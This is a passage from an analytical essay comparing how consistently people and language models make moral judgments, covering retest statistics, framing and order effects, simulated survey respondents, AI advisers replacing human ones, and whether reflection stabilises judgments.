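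Outside morality, *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* reaches the opposite conclusion from the one the table suggests. It reports that models' scores on personality questionnaires vary significantly more than people's do, and that models' answers are highly sensitive to rewording. But to put its correlations for people and its variances for models on the same scale, we would need to know how much people's scores differ from each other. If the spread of scores is the same on both occasions and nobody's average drifts, then

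variance within a person = (1 − *r*) × variance across people

Suppose scores on a five-point scale have a variance of .49 across people and a retest correlation of .8. The variance within a person is then .2 × .49, or about .10. A model whose score has a variance of .05 over 100 runs would be steadier than the average person, and one with a variance of .20 would be less steady. The correlation alone isn't enough to make this comparison, because the same .8 would imply a larger variance within each person if people's scores were more spread out.

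*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) tests whether models reason at the same level of moral development across six dilemmas, using the stages proposed by the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg. On a measure where 1 means perfect agreement, every model scored above .90, while people, according to the paper, typically score well below .60. The paper attributes people's lower scores to sensitivity to context, which it suggests the models lack. These scores compare answers to different dilemmas, so they are little guide to retesting, where a model could argue at the same stage every time and still reverse its verdict.

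### Does rewording sway models more than people?

People's moral judgments also depend on how a question is worded. *The (un)reliability of moral judgments*, a forum post surveying experiments, found only one that directly tested wording. Half the participants read that throwing a switch would result in one death and doing nothing would result in five. The other half read that throwing the switch would save five people and doing nothing would save one. The two groups gave noticeably different answers, although the survey notes that some framing effects in other fields disappeared once researchers described the problem more fully.

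Most such experiments give each wording to a different group of people, which makes it hard to tell how many people the wording sways. Suppose 60% of one group approves of throwing the switch and 40% of the other does. The wording might have changed the answers of just 20% of people, all in the same direction, or it might have changed everyone's, with 60% going from yes to no and 40% going from no to yes.

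In *Moral framing effects within subjects*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) criticize all earlier experiments on moral framing for showing different framings to different people. They tested the same people under different framings, for four types of framing effect. They conclude that the results strengthen the case against the reliability of some moral judgments.

Even this design needs a retest alongside it. Someone who says yes 86% of the time under both wordings isn't sensitive to the wording at all, but their answers to the two wordings will still differ 24% of the time. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are a respondent's chances of saying yes under each wording, then

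disagreement between wordings = average disagreement within each wording + (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Only the last term measures the effect of the wording. To estimate it, researchers have to ask each person both versions of the question more than once. People may notice that the versions are equivalent and deliberately give matching answers, which would hide the effect.

Models are easy to retest repeatedly because they don't remember being asked before. But averages can hide a model's contradictions just as they can hide people's. When Huang asked the model Luna whether it approved of an action and whether it opposed it, Luna gave the same answer to both questions 40% of the time. Because the cases where it said yes twice and the cases where it said no twice nearly cancelled out, the usual check, which compares the averages for the two questions, showed a gap of only .08 out of a maximum of 1.

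When Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, Luna did show a preference for whichever label affirmed the question. It favoured "approve" when he asked whether it approved and "oppose" when he asked whether it opposed. The pull was .42, the largest of any configuration he tested. An experiment that compared people and models on just one pair of wordings could easily miss this preference.

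The most direct evidence that models are more sensitive to wording than people are comes from Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), who studied this yes-or-no bias. According to Huang, they found that models contradicted themselves on approve-and-oppose questions far more than human sensitivity to framing would predict, and did so consistently across repeated answers. But the newer models Huang tested, from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 5, differ too much from each other for this to be a general rule. The finding also covers only one kind of wording change, so it doesn't show that models are more sensitive to others, such as telling a story in the third person.

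The usual experiments don't allow a comparison of order effects in people and models. In people, the effect comes from earlier questions. According to *The (un)reliability of moral judgments*, people seem willing to judge a case more strictly after seeing another one, but not more leniently, and judgments of difficult cases seem more easily affected. Huang's models answered each question in a new conversation, so no earlier dilemma could influence them. Testing whether models show the same effect would require putting several dilemmas in one conversation.

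### An experiment that would treat both alike

A fair comparison would give people and models the same questions, the same answer options and the same changes of layout. Huang's 20 dilemmas would be a good start, since models have already answered them more than a million times and researchers have published how people chose when asked once. The experiment would need more questions, though, and these could be about kidney patients and everyday quarrels. If someone reverses 14% of their judgments on average, a retest with 20 questions would estimate that person's reversal rate with a standard error of about 8 percentage points. With 60 questions, the standard error would be about 4.5 points.

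People would need at least three sessions. Only about a third of the people who passed Keswani and colleagues' attention checks completed three sessions, and only 132 completed all five, so asking for many more sessions would leave a small and perhaps unusually conscientious sample. Each question could appear twice in exactly the same form and once with its options reversed. Comparing the two identical versions would measure how much answers ordinarily vary, and comparing them with the reversed version would show how much more they vary when the layout changes. A second group of questions could test wording by keeping the layout fixed and changing the phrasing.

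Both people and models should be able to say that they can't decide, and researchers should count those answers separately. Collecting some answers in free text would also help. Huang had models state their decisions in their own words, without a list of options, and a second model then recorded which side they had taken. When models from two different families scored the same answers, they agreed on 99.3% of them. The same method could work for people, and it would remove any preference for the word "yes" or for the first option on a list.

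The researchers would then calculate pairwise disagreement for each respondent and place each model within the distribution of people, at its default temperature and at one other setting. They would also need to report the results for easy and hard questions separately. A question that divides people may be easy for a model, so they could sort the questions twice, once by how evenly people split and once by how close the model's own ratings are. A model might be steadier than most people on questions that divide people, but less steady on questions where its own ratings are close.

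## When is human consistency the right standard for a model?

If an experiment like this found that a model contradicts itself as often as the average person, that could be acceptable or not, depending on what the model is for. Human consistency matters most obviously when the model has to predict what particular people will say, because someone whose answers change is hard to predict however well you know them.

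### Predicting particular people

*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes simulations of 1,052 Americans. An automated interviewer spent about two hours asking each person about their life and opinions. The researchers then gave each transcript to the language model GPT-4o and told it to answer survey questions as that person would. The participants answered the same questions themselves, and again two weeks later.

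On 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans' attitudes and circumstances, the simulations matched participants' answers 68.85% of the time, and participants repeated their own answers 81.25% of the time. Park and colleagues divide the first figure by the second to get a normalized accuracy of .85.

There is good reason to adjust a model's score for how often people repeat their own earlier answers. A model that predicts 70% of answers has done well if people repeat only 75% of them, and badly if they repeat 99%. But the retest rate isn't really a "human ceiling" on the model's score, because a good predictor can beat it.

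Suppose someone chooses patient A 86% of the time. Two of their answers will match 76% of the time, a pairwise disagreement of 24%. A model that always predicts A is right 86% of the time, so its normalized accuracy is 1.13 (86% divided by 76%). The score exceeds 1 only because the model has learned the person's usual answer, whereas a single earlier answer is sometimes the unusual one.

The true limit is the probability of the person's most frequent answer, *p*. If *M* is the chance that two of their answers match, then

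*M* ≤ *p* ≤ √*M*

*M* is the sum of the squared probabilities of all the possible answers. If we replace one factor in each square with *p*, the largest of these probabilities, the sum can't decrease. The new sum equals *p* because the probabilities add up to 1, so the first inequality holds. The second holds because *p*² is one of the squares in the original sum.

With a retest figure of 81.25%, the limit is therefore between 81% and 90%, and the simulations reached between 76% and 85% of the best possible score. This assumes that people answered independently the second time, rather than remembering their first answer. The limit equals the retest figure only if each person is either certain of an answer or chooses at random among several. When 14% of people reverse their answer to a two-way question, the limit is 86% if all the reversals come from a few people who answer at random, but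 92% if everyone is equally likely to reverse.

Correlations have the same problem. If people's scores on two occasions correlate at *r*, a perfect measure of their lasting views would correlate at √*r* with either set of scores. For single sacrificial dilemmas, *r* was .66, so the best possible correlation would be about .81.

Retest agreement is still a useful benchmark. A simulation that reached it would predict someone's next answer as well as one of their earlier answers does, so it could replace asking them once. It might not be good enough to replace asking them several times and taking the majority answer.

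A later version of the paper used Claude Opus 5.5 to simulate participants from their interviews and their answers to other survey questions. In a test with 200 participants, these simulations matched 73% of people's answers, compared with 61% for simulations based only on demographic facts such as age and party. The participants matched 80% of their own answers when retested. But many of the questions are about facts, such as whether someone has a supervisor at work. In the interviews, participants stated or implied their answers to 70% of the questions about facts and behaviour, but only 24% of those about social and moral attitudes. The overall score may therefore overstate how well an interview reveals someone's moral views.

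### People who waver are harder to predict

Keswani and colleagues directly tested how well models predict people's moral choices, using their kidney-allocation data. For each participant, they trained two kinds of neural network on 80% of that person's choices and tested them on the rest. They also trained GPT-2, an old language model, on half of everyone's choices, pooled.

All three methods made more errors on people whose answers and fitted models were both unstable than on people for whom both were stable. The gap was about 16 percentage points for the individual networks and 5 points for GPT-2. GPT-2 did worse than the individual networks for every group, so learning general preferences was no substitute for learning each person's own.

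A gap of 16 points could arise even if the networks had learned the wavering people's usual answers as well as the steady people's. Suppose a steady person gives their usual answer 95% of the time and a wavering person does so 80% of the time. A model that always predicted each person's usual answer would be wrong 5% of the time for the first and 20% for the second, a gap of 15 points. Inconsistent answers are also harder to learn from. And the comparison is partly circular, because the researchers put people in the unstable group if models fitted to their choices kept changing, which is likely when someone is hard to model for any reason.

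The networks' predictions also became less accurate over time. Keswani and colleagues trained a network on a person's choices in one session and tested it on the same person's choices in later ones. For the least stable group, errors increased with the gap between training and testing when the training data came from the first, third or fourth session. When the data came from the second, the trend was in the same direction but not quite significant (*p* = .06).

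Constant noise can't explain this, because it would cause as many errors the next day as a week later. Either these people's preferences drifted or their answers became noisier, perhaps because they were tired of the task. The pairs that appeared twice within each session could help distinguish these explanations. If people contradicted themselves more within later sessions, their answers were getting noisier. If not, drift is more likely, and anyone using the model would need to keep asking people for new answers.

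### Imitating the spread of answers

Pollsters simulating a whole population need something different from a good prediction for each person. Suppose 100 people each choose patient A 70% of the time.

| What the model does | Correct predictions | Split across 100 people |
|---|---|---|
| Always predicts A | 70% | 100–0 |
| Predicts A at random 70% of the time | 58% | About 70–30 |

The first method predicts individuals better, but it makes a divided public look unanimous. The second gets the split right because its answers vary as much as people's do. Two of its answers for the same person differ 42% of the time, as do two of the person's own answers. For this purpose, a model should be only as consistent as people are.

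A model can serve both purposes if it reports a probability instead of a verdict. One way to score a probability is to square its distance from the outcome, counting A as 1 and B as 0. If the outcome is A 70% of the time, a forecast of 70% for A has an expected penalty of .21 and a forecast of 100% has one of .30, so reporting the true probability gives the lower penalty.

Real simulations have tended to show too little variation. Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to create a "digital twin" of each person in three recent American surveys. Across nearly 300 questions, the twins' results differed from the real ones by an average of 12 percentage points. For instance, 38% of Americans thought it acceptable for immigration officers to wear face coverings, compared with 17% of the twins.

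Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic polls capture the diversity of public opinion* (2026) found that 47% of the questions had at least one answer that no twin chose. This didn't happen on any question in the human surveys. When asked whether China or the United States benefits more from their trade, 98% of twins said China, compared with 42% of people.

China was also the most common answer among people, so a model that gave the most likely answer for every person would produce roughly this result. But that can't be the only problem, because on another question the twins rarely gave people's most common answer. Asked how well "keeps his promises" describes Donald Trump, 40% of Americans said "not at all well", compared with only 3% of the twins. 92% of the twins chose one of the two middle answers, compared with 43% of people.

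Differences between groups can be too large even when the overall spread is too small. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) found that the twins tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups. A model that relies heavily on group labels would make Democrats too much like each other and too different from Republicans.

More information about each person helps. In the later version of Park and colleagues' study, simulations based on demographic facts produced 70% of the real spread of answers, and those using interviews and survey answers produced 87%. But training a model to predict people can make this kind of failure worse. The researchers trained a smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, on participants' own responses and tested it on games in which people decide whether to share money or cooperate. The model gave almost everyone the same answer, which brought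 its average error down to .24 on a scale from 0 to 1. That was better than the .27 to .29 of the other simulations and close to the .21 by which people differed from their own earlier choices.

When simulated answers vary too little, they can mislead research on moral judgment. Psychologists often measure an effect by dividing the difference between two groups by the spread of answers within them, so too small a spread makes the effect look too large. Park and colleagues simulated five experiments, including one on how a person's intentions affect how much others blame them. Across the five, even the simulations with the most information overestimated effects by a median factor of 4.9, partly because their answers varied too little. The number of participants needed to detect an effect is roughly inversely proportional to the square of its size, so a researcher who relied on an estimate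 4.9 times too large would recruit only about 1/24 of the people needed.

Raising a model's temperature would make its answers vary more, but not necessarily on the cases where people's answers vary. A model with a pairwise disagreement of 11% on every kidney pair would match people's average in Boerstler and colleagues' second experiment, but its answers would vary too much on the easy pairs and too little on the contested ones.

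Human mistakes also have patterns that random noise doesn't reproduce. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) reports that digital twins reproduced individuals' patterns of survey answers better than they simulated human decisions, where they behaved more like the perfectly rational agents of economic theory. Park and colleagues likewise found that their simulations were too rational in the money games, and that using interviews and survey answers didn't fix this.

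### Replacing an adviser

Human consistency is also relevant as a natural minimum when a model takes over a job that a person does now. Suppose a hospital asks an adviser which of two patients should get a kidney, and the adviser, if asked twice about the same contested case, would give different answers 20% of the time. If the hospital switches to a model that would do so 30% of the time, the choice of patient will depend more often on when the hospital asks. If the model's figure is 20% or lower, the hospital can't object to its inconsistency without also objecting to the adviser's.

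A model has to be compared with the adviser it would replace, but the kidney studies tested members of the public. Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that medical professionals might decide differently. Professionals might also be more consistent, in which case a model that only matched the public's consistency would be less consistent than the professionals it replaced.

A more serious objection is that one model may advise thousands of people, so its errors recur, whereas different advisers' errors partly cancel out. Suppose 1,000 hospitals face the same kind of case, which has a correct answer. If each has its own adviser, and each adviser independently has a 14% chance of being wrong, about 140 hospitals will make the wrong decision. If they all use one model that always gives the same answer to the same kind of case, and is wrong on 14% of the kinds of case, either all 1,000 hospitals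 will make the wrong decision or none will. The average number of errors is the same, but a patient whom the model wrongly turns down can't get a different answer by going to another hospital.

Asking the steady model for a second opinion also doesn't reduce errors. If a hospital asks three independent advisers who are each wrong 14% of the time and follows the majority, it will be wrong about 5% of the time. If it asks the steady model three times, it will still be wrong 14% of the time. Making the model less steady doesn't solve this, because repetition only helps when the model's usual answer is right. If it gives the wrong answer 80% of the time on some case, the majority of three runs will be wrong 90% of the time.

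Human errors aren't fully independent either, since advisers share training and prejudices. If each of *n* advisers is wrong with probability *e*, and the correlation between any two advisers' errors is *ρ*, then

variance of the share who are wrong = *e*(1 − *e*) × (*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*)

For 1,000 hospitals and *e* = .14, the number of hospitals with errors has a standard deviation of about 11 if errors are independent and 347 if everyone makes the same ones. A correlation of only .2 raises the standard deviation from 11 to about 155. Human advisers may therefore offer much less protection than the independent case suggests, but still more than a single model.

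The Pew surveys show that asking the same model many times can help very little. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) explains that each twin had its own profile and answered independently, which should have allowed for more variation between individuals. Each survey had more than 3,000 twins, enough to reduce random error to about one percentage point. The average error was still 12 points, because the twins tended to be wrong in the same direction. The twins' answers were predictions, but a model that gives advice could have the same problem.

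A shared error can be corrected for everyone at once, but somebody has to notice it first, which is harder if every hospital gets the same answer. So although matching human advisers is a reasonable minimum for consistency, it is too low a standard for accuracy when one model replaces many of them. To do as well as the panel of three, the model would have to be wrong only 5% of the time.

In all of these uses, the standard is what people actually say or do, even when they are tired, so the model doesn't have to predict what they would conclude if they were rested and had more time to think.

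## Does reflection make moral judgments more stable?

Reflection seems to make people's moral judgments more stable, but only in some ways. If a few minutes' thought were enough to settle their answers, we could learn little about how a reflective person judges from the inconsistency researchers have measured.

Reflection might make a person's moral judgments more stable, make them more coherent, or change what the person judges to be right. Suppose Nora wavers over whether to divert the trolley but firmly opposes dropping a man through a trapdoor into its path. Reflection might end her wavering, so that she says "divert" every week. It might convince her that the two cases are morally alike, so that she judges them the same way. Or it might turn her against diverting the trolley. These effects don't always occur together. Nora could give the same incoherent pair of answers for years, but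 she can't make two conflicting judgments agree without changing at least one of them.

Experiments on reflection have mostly tested whether it makes judgments more coherent or shifts them. None of those described here asked the same people the same question several times with and without reflection, which would show directly whether reflection reduces reversals. The retests offer only hints. In the dilemma study, people who did well on trick puzzles reversed their judgments very slightly less often, and in the kidney experiments, excluding quick answers didn't make people look more consistent.

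### Reconsidering similar cases

The best evidence that reflection helps concerns coherence. In the main experiment of *Fallible but improvable*, a study presented at the 2026 conference of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology, 1,313 people judged five pairs of morally equivalent cases on a six-point scale, then judged them again. The inconsistency score adds up the gaps between the ratings of the two cases in each pair, so it runs from 0 to 25.

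In the second round, one group saw the cases one at a time and another saw each pair side by side. A third group looked at their earlier answers, said whether these were consistent, and then saw the pairs side by side.

| Second round | Score before | Score after | Average reduction | Inconsistent pairs fully resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One case at a time | 5.11 | 3.68 | 23% | 38% |
| Side by side | 5.10 | 2.98 | 38% | 52% |
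| Side by side, after a consistency question | 5.26 | 2.82 | 48% | 51% |

(The reductions average each person's own percentage, so they differ a little from what the average scores imply.)

Showing the pairs together clearly helped. The consistency question may have added nothing, since the extra ten points could be due to chance (*p* = .069) and people resolved no more pairs with the question than without. People who admitted they were inconsistent were more likely to resolve the inconsistency, but some resolved it without admitting it, and others admitted it but didn't resolve it.

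People may be bad at checking their own moral judgments for consistency. *Do people better recognize inconsistencies in others' moral judgments than their own?* (Luptakova, Galizzi and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 814 and 1,623 people in the UK. Participants were more likely to spot inconsistency in someone else's judgments than in their own. So discussing moral judgments with others might make them more coherent than thinking about them alone.

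Random noise can't explain the whole improvement. If people had just answered afresh, luck would have made some inconsistent pairs consistent and some consistent pairs inconsistent, leaving the average inconsistency score unchanged. But the score fell by 28% even when people saw one case at a time. Participants may have guessed what the researchers wanted, though, because people who are asked the same questions again may infer that something needs fixing. Much inconsistency also remained. Across the three groups, people left 30% of their inconsistent pairs unchanged and made 7% worse.

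To become more coherent, people also have to change some of their answers, which counts as instability on a retest. If someone rates two matching cases 2 and 5, then later rates both 3, their inconsistency on that pair drops from 3 to 0. But both ratings have changed, and one has crossed the middle of the scale. The experiment had only two rounds, so it can't show whether the new answers last.

There is a little evidence that such changes can last. In two other experiments, people who strongly endorsed a utilitarian principle considered a dilemma in which nearly everyone rejects the action with the best overall results. They then endorsed the principle less, and the change was still present several hours later. The dilemma study was a much harder test, because people had a week to return to their old answers, and they did so in about a third of reversals. The two experiments also measured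 belief in a general principle, which may be more stable than a judgment about a particular case.

### Philosophers who already knew the cases

Philosophers have had years to reflect on the trolley problem, so irrelevant influences should affect their judgments less than other people's. In *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) asked 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects to judge pairs of trolley cases. Everyone judged a case where someone diverts the trolley with a switch. Half also judged a case where someone pushes a man into the trolley's path, and the rest judged one where someone drops him into its path through a trapdoor. They rated each case on a scale from 1 ("extremely morally good") through 4 ("neither good nor bad") to 7 ("extremely morally bad").

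Participants gave the switch an average of 3.2, on the good side of the scale, when they judged it first, and 4.2, on the bad side, when they judged it second. The order mattered much less for pushing, which averaged 5.5 when judged first and 5.2 when judged second.

This order effect may arise partly because people try to judge similar cases alike. Someone who has just called pushing a man wrong may feel obliged to say the same about the switch. When the switch came first, 24% of people rated it the same as the push, compared with 45% when it came second. Trying to be consistent doesn't determine which judgment to change, so the answer can depend on which case came first.

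Schwitzgebel and Cushman told half the participants to consider arguments on both sides and how they would respond to variants of the case or other ways of describing it. These participants also had to wait 15 seconds before answering. They took about twice as long as the others (a median of 98 seconds on the first case, compared with 49), so they probably did think more. Their order effects were no smaller, and the study was big enough to have a 95% chance of detecting even a small difference. Philosophers did no better than the other academics.

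Reflection did change the verdicts. Participants in the reflection group judged pushing and dropping more harshly, and 39% of them rated their two cases the same, compared with 54% of the others. Rating the cases differently may still be coherent. According to the doctrine of double effect, it is worse to use someone's death as a means of saving others than to cause it as a side effect. If that is right, people should rate the two cases differently.

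The same participants then chose between two responses to a disaster. In one version, a disease will kill 800 people unless the authorities act. One programme will save 200 for certain, and the other has a one-in-four chance of saving everyone. When the options were worded in terms of people saved, 32% of philosophers chose the gamble, compared with 79% when they were worded in terms of deaths. The figures for other academics were 43% and 83%. Reflection didn't reduce the effect of wording here either, although the instructions were close to a suggestion to restate "saved" as "die".

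One objection is that people might read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the safe option better under that wording. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that, if so, the wording should have mattered as much in the second scenario as in the first, but people's second answers moved towards their first. They allow that there may be other ways to defend the answers as rational.

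Expertise in ethics didn't reduce the effect of the order in which people saw the cases. Among professors who specialised in ethics, 26% rated the two trolley cases equally when the switch case came first and 56% when it came second, compared with 42% and 52% of the other philosophers. The larger effect among specialists could be due to chance. The 40% of philosophers who said they'd had a stable opinion about the trolley problem before the study were no less affected by the order, so researchers can't identify people with settled views just by asking them.

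The evidence is less clear on whether the order of cases also changes people's principles. In an earlier experiment, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012, *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*) found that 62% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect after seeing the cases in one order and 46% after seeing them in the other. In the later study, the figures were 59% and 62%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

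Since these experiments compare people who saw different orders, philosophers could still be very steady on a retest that keeps the order the same.

### Different answers, or steadier ones?

Thinking about reasons also seems to change people's moral judgments. *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) describes three experiments by Nyx Ng, Dillon Luke and Bertram Gawronski, with 165, 249 and 503 participants. Each person judged 48 dilemmas, which varied in the good and bad consequences of acting and in whether a moral norm forbade the action or called for it. This let the researchers separately measure people's sensitivity to consequences, their sensitivity to norms, and their general preference for acting or doing nothing.

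In all three experiments, people who thought about reasons for their choices were more sensitive to norms than people who relied on intuition. But sensitivity to consequences increased only in the second experiment, and the preference for action rose in the first, fell in the second and didn't change in the third. Time spent thinking didn't account for the greater sensitivity to norms, and people who reflected on their intuitions instead of their reasons didn't show it.

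A shift like this doesn't necessarily make anyone's judgments more stable. In the model the researchers used, a judgment follows the consequences with probability *C*. If it doesn't, it follows the norm with probability *N*, and otherwise it follows the general preference. Suppose someone with a *C* of .2 and no preference either way is judging an action that a norm forbids but that does more good than harm. If reflection raises their *N* from .3 to .5, their chance of accepting the action falls from 48% to 40%, but the chance that two of their judgments disagree only falls from 50% to 48%.

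*On Second Thought* (Kneer, Colaço and colleagues, 2021) tried four ways to make people reflect and found almost no effect. It tested a common objection to surveys about thought experiments, that quick answers from the public don't matter because philosophers care only about careful judgments. Some participants had to wait 40 to 60 seconds before answering. Others expected double pay for a "right" answer, knew they would have to explain their answer, or solved a maths puzzle first.

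The thought experiments were about knowledge and the meaning of names, not morality. In one, a woman looks at a clock that stopped days ago but happens to show the correct time, and participants say whether she knows what time it is. Most philosophers think she doesn't. None of the four methods made a detectable difference among 179 people. In a follow-up with 264 people, offering more money moved answers away from the philosophers' view. From five studies with more than 1,800 people, Kneer and colleagues conclude that people make the same judgments whether or not they are prompted to reflect.

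The shifts in the other experiments suggest that moral questions may be different. Kneer and colleagues also compared the proportion of people giving each answer, which can stay the same while individuals become more consistent. If 60% of a group says the woman knows the time, each member might give that answer on 60% of occasions, or 60% of them might always give it while the other 40% never do.

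### Thinking more within one framing

Koriat and Adiv's model of how people form opinions suggests why reflection could reduce reversals but leave framing effects unchanged, or even make them worse. In a simplified version, a person goes with the majority of the considerations that come to mind. Suppose 70% of the considerations Nora could think of favour diverting the trolley when she sees the switch case first, but only 40% do when she has just judged the pushing case.

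| Considerations weighed | Says "divert" when the switch comes first | Says "divert" after the pushing case | Gap due to order | Pairwise disagreement when the switch comes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% | 30 points | 42% |
| 3 | 78% | 35% | 43 points | 34% |
| 25 | 98% | 15% | 83 points | 3% |

The longer Nora thinks, the more consistently she answers the same question when the cases come in the same order, but the more her answer depends on that order. Thinking will remove this dependence only if it brings in considerations that the order had kept out, for example if she asks what she would have said if the cases had come in reverse order. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's instructions encouraged something like this, and the order effects did not detectably grow or shrink.

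Some evidence suggests that deliberation entrenches people's views. In one set of experiments where people saw reasons and evidence about moral questions, those who deliberated more tended to be more confident in their judgments, but not more likely to change them. The people who changed their minds did so because they relied less on their intuitions.

### Models that reason before answering

Many newer language models write out a long chain of reasoning before they give a verdict, which is the nearest thing they have to deliberation. As an extra check, *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* tested four of these models on 1,200 original and rewritten Reddit posts, with different instructions, and 19.4% of their verdicts changed. The rate ranged from 17.2% for o3-mini to 22.9% for QwQ-32B. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that explicit deliberation doesn't eliminate the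 disagreement that different instructions cause.

Reasoning may still make verdicts more stable. On the unaltered posts in the same sample, ordinary models changed 22 to 28% of their verdicts when the structured instructions varied. The comparison is loose, because the 19.4% is an average over the whole sample and most of the reasoning models have no ordinary counterpart in the study. A cleaner test would run one model with its reasoning turned on and off. All four models are also old. Wording and order had only small effects on Claude Opus 5, a much newer model, when it reasoned as much as it could.

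Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also examined 9,831 reasoning traces from the three models that show them. In 46% of the traces, the model rechecked its conclusion or considered another interpretation. On posts where this happened under all three sets of instructions, verdicts agreed across the instructions 38% of the time, compared with 76% on posts where it never happened.

Hard cases seem to cause both rechecking and instability, so a link between the two doesn't show that rechecking makes a model less stable. When one model rechecked its verdict on a post, other models rechecked theirs on the same post 85% of the time. People also took longer over their unusual answers in the kidney experiments. But QwQ-32B's rechecking seems to achieve little. It rechecked often, and van Nuenen and Sachdeva describe it as cycling through alternatives with "but wait" without settling on a conclusion.

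### Training a model to argue well

*Consistency Is Not Validity*, a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind, tests whether a model that learns to argue better also learns to judge better. The researchers used a larger model to extract dilemmas from four nineteenth-century novels, and a logic program to check that each one was a real conflict, in which a person could fulfil either of two duties but not both. Of 185 candidates, 156 passed. The researchers paired each of the 156 with five ethical perspectives, such as utilitarianism and Kantian ethics, to make 780 training prompts.

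For each prompt, a small model called Gemma-4 4B wrote eight arguments. The same model then acted as the judge. It compared all 28 pairs of arguments twice, with the order reversed the second time, and if its preference changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie. A formula turned these results into a strength *s* for each argument:

*P*(argument *i* beats argument *j*) = e^*s*ᵢ / (e^*s*ᵢ + *ν*e^*s*ⱼ)

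When *ν* is 1, this is the Bradley–Terry model from the kidney experiments. A larger *ν* allows ties. If *ν* is 1.5, two equally strong arguments each win 40% of the time and tie the other 20%. Training then made the model more likely to write arguments that scored above the average of the other seven, after a penalty for length. The training signal applied only to the visible answer, not to the reasoning before it, and no part of the process checked whether a verdict was right.

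The researchers then tested the model on new material. They measured consistency by reversing the order of the options in 680 ambiguous moral scenarios, and validity with 1,391 posts asking for everyday advice and 709 fables with a known moral.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changed when the options swapped places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Sided with the narrator whichever party told the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
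| Accepted the framing in the user's post | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Chose the correct moral of a fable from five | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became much more consistent and more decisive. It used "must" and "should" more often in its arguments and gave direct verdicts instead of hedged advice. But it was no better at resisting the narrator, accepted the user's assumptions slightly more often, and understood fables slightly less well.

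Only the third row supports the claim that training made the model easier to sway. The increase there is small, and the model scored its own answers, though scoring by a larger model showed a somewhat bigger increase of 4.3 points. The study also covers only one small model, trained once in each of three ways. All three improved consistency, but none improved results on the validity tests.

The researchers suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts learns to do so in the easiest way, by accepting whatever premises the user supplies. The untrained model behaved similarly when its prompt included four worked examples. It changed its verdict only 2.1% of the time when the options swapped places, but accepted the user's framing in 29% of posts. Like Nora's after 25 considerations, its verdicts were more stable within a given framing but depended more on which framing it was given.

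The trained model's consistency didn't carry over to other tasks. When it compared human-written arguments, its preference depended on their order 38.5% of the time, up from 29.9% before training.

After training, the model's reasoning on the training dilemmas shrank from 392 to 265 words while its answers grew longer, so this isn't really a test of reflection. When the researchers also applied the training signal to the reasoning, the reasoning grew by 47%. That version was about as consistent as the main one, but on the advice posts it accepted the user's framing almost 6 percentage points more often.

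### Longer reflection

All of this reflection was brief. The instructions led people to spend about 50 more seconds on the first trolley case and about 30 more on the second, and the longest follow-up of a change of mind lasted several hours. Kneer and colleagues tested what they call "thin" reflection, meaning attention and effort. Some philosophers mean a thicker kind, in which a person discusses the case with somebody else, varies the details and works out what each answer implies. Kneer and colleagues doubt that philosophers' own judgments usually come from such a process, but a person could still go through it.

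A short experiment can show that asking people to think carefully for a minute doesn't remove a bias, but it can't show what more thought would do. In *Fallible but improvable*, people who saw one case at a time lowered their average inconsistency score from 5.11 to 3.68. If each new round removed the same share of the remaining inconsistency, the score would fall to about 1 after five rounds. If people fixed the obvious inconsistencies first and didn't know how to resolve the rest, it would stay near 3.7. Both predictions fit the two rounds of data equally well.

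The philosophers' answers are the closest thing to evidence about the effects of years of reflection, but they answered in a minute or two and may have reacted afresh instead of drawing on views they had worked out over their careers. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found their own result surprising, and are still inclined to think that order and wording wouldn't much sway people with enough expertise, such as Judith Jarvis Thomson, who wrote some of the best-known papers on the trolley problem.

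Long reflection might also make each person's moral judgments stable without leading different people to the same conclusions. Suppose one student first learns the trolley problem as a choice about pushing a man off a footbridge, and another learns it as a choice about pulling a switch. After decades of careful thought, each might have coherent views that never change on a retest, but they might still disagree because they started with different versions.

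## Is human-level variability good enough for a stand-in for idealized reflection?

After decades of reflection, each of those students would give the same answers on every retest. Theories of idealized judgment generally call for this stability, and people today fall well short of it. A stand-in that varies as much as people do would keep a fault that idealization ought to remove. But these theories also allow for questions that reflection can't settle, and a stand-in that answered those firmly every time would be misleading too.

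### What theories of idealization say about stability

In 1952, Roderick Firth made consistency part of his definition of an ideal observer. He proposed that calling an act right means that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way. Besides being consistent, this observer knows every non-moral fact, can vividly imagine how everyone concerned would feel, has no personal stake or passions, and is otherwise normal. Jason Kawall explains in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories* (2006) that, on theories like this, the observer's approval makes an act right rather than detecting that it is right. If an observer approved of diverting the trolley on Monday and disapproved on Tuesday, the same act would be right on Monday and wrong on Tuesday.

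Firth used the ideal observer to explain what makes moral claims true, not to tell people how to reason. Kawall points out that you can reliably predict how a bat will react without having echolocation yourself. Likewise, a stand-in doesn't have to be omniscient, as long as it usually reaches the ideal observer's verdict. But inconsistency limits how often it can do so. If each question has one ideal verdict, a stand-in that reverses itself 14% of the time when asked again (the human average for sacrificial dilemmas) is wrong at least about 8% of the time, even if its usual answer is always right.

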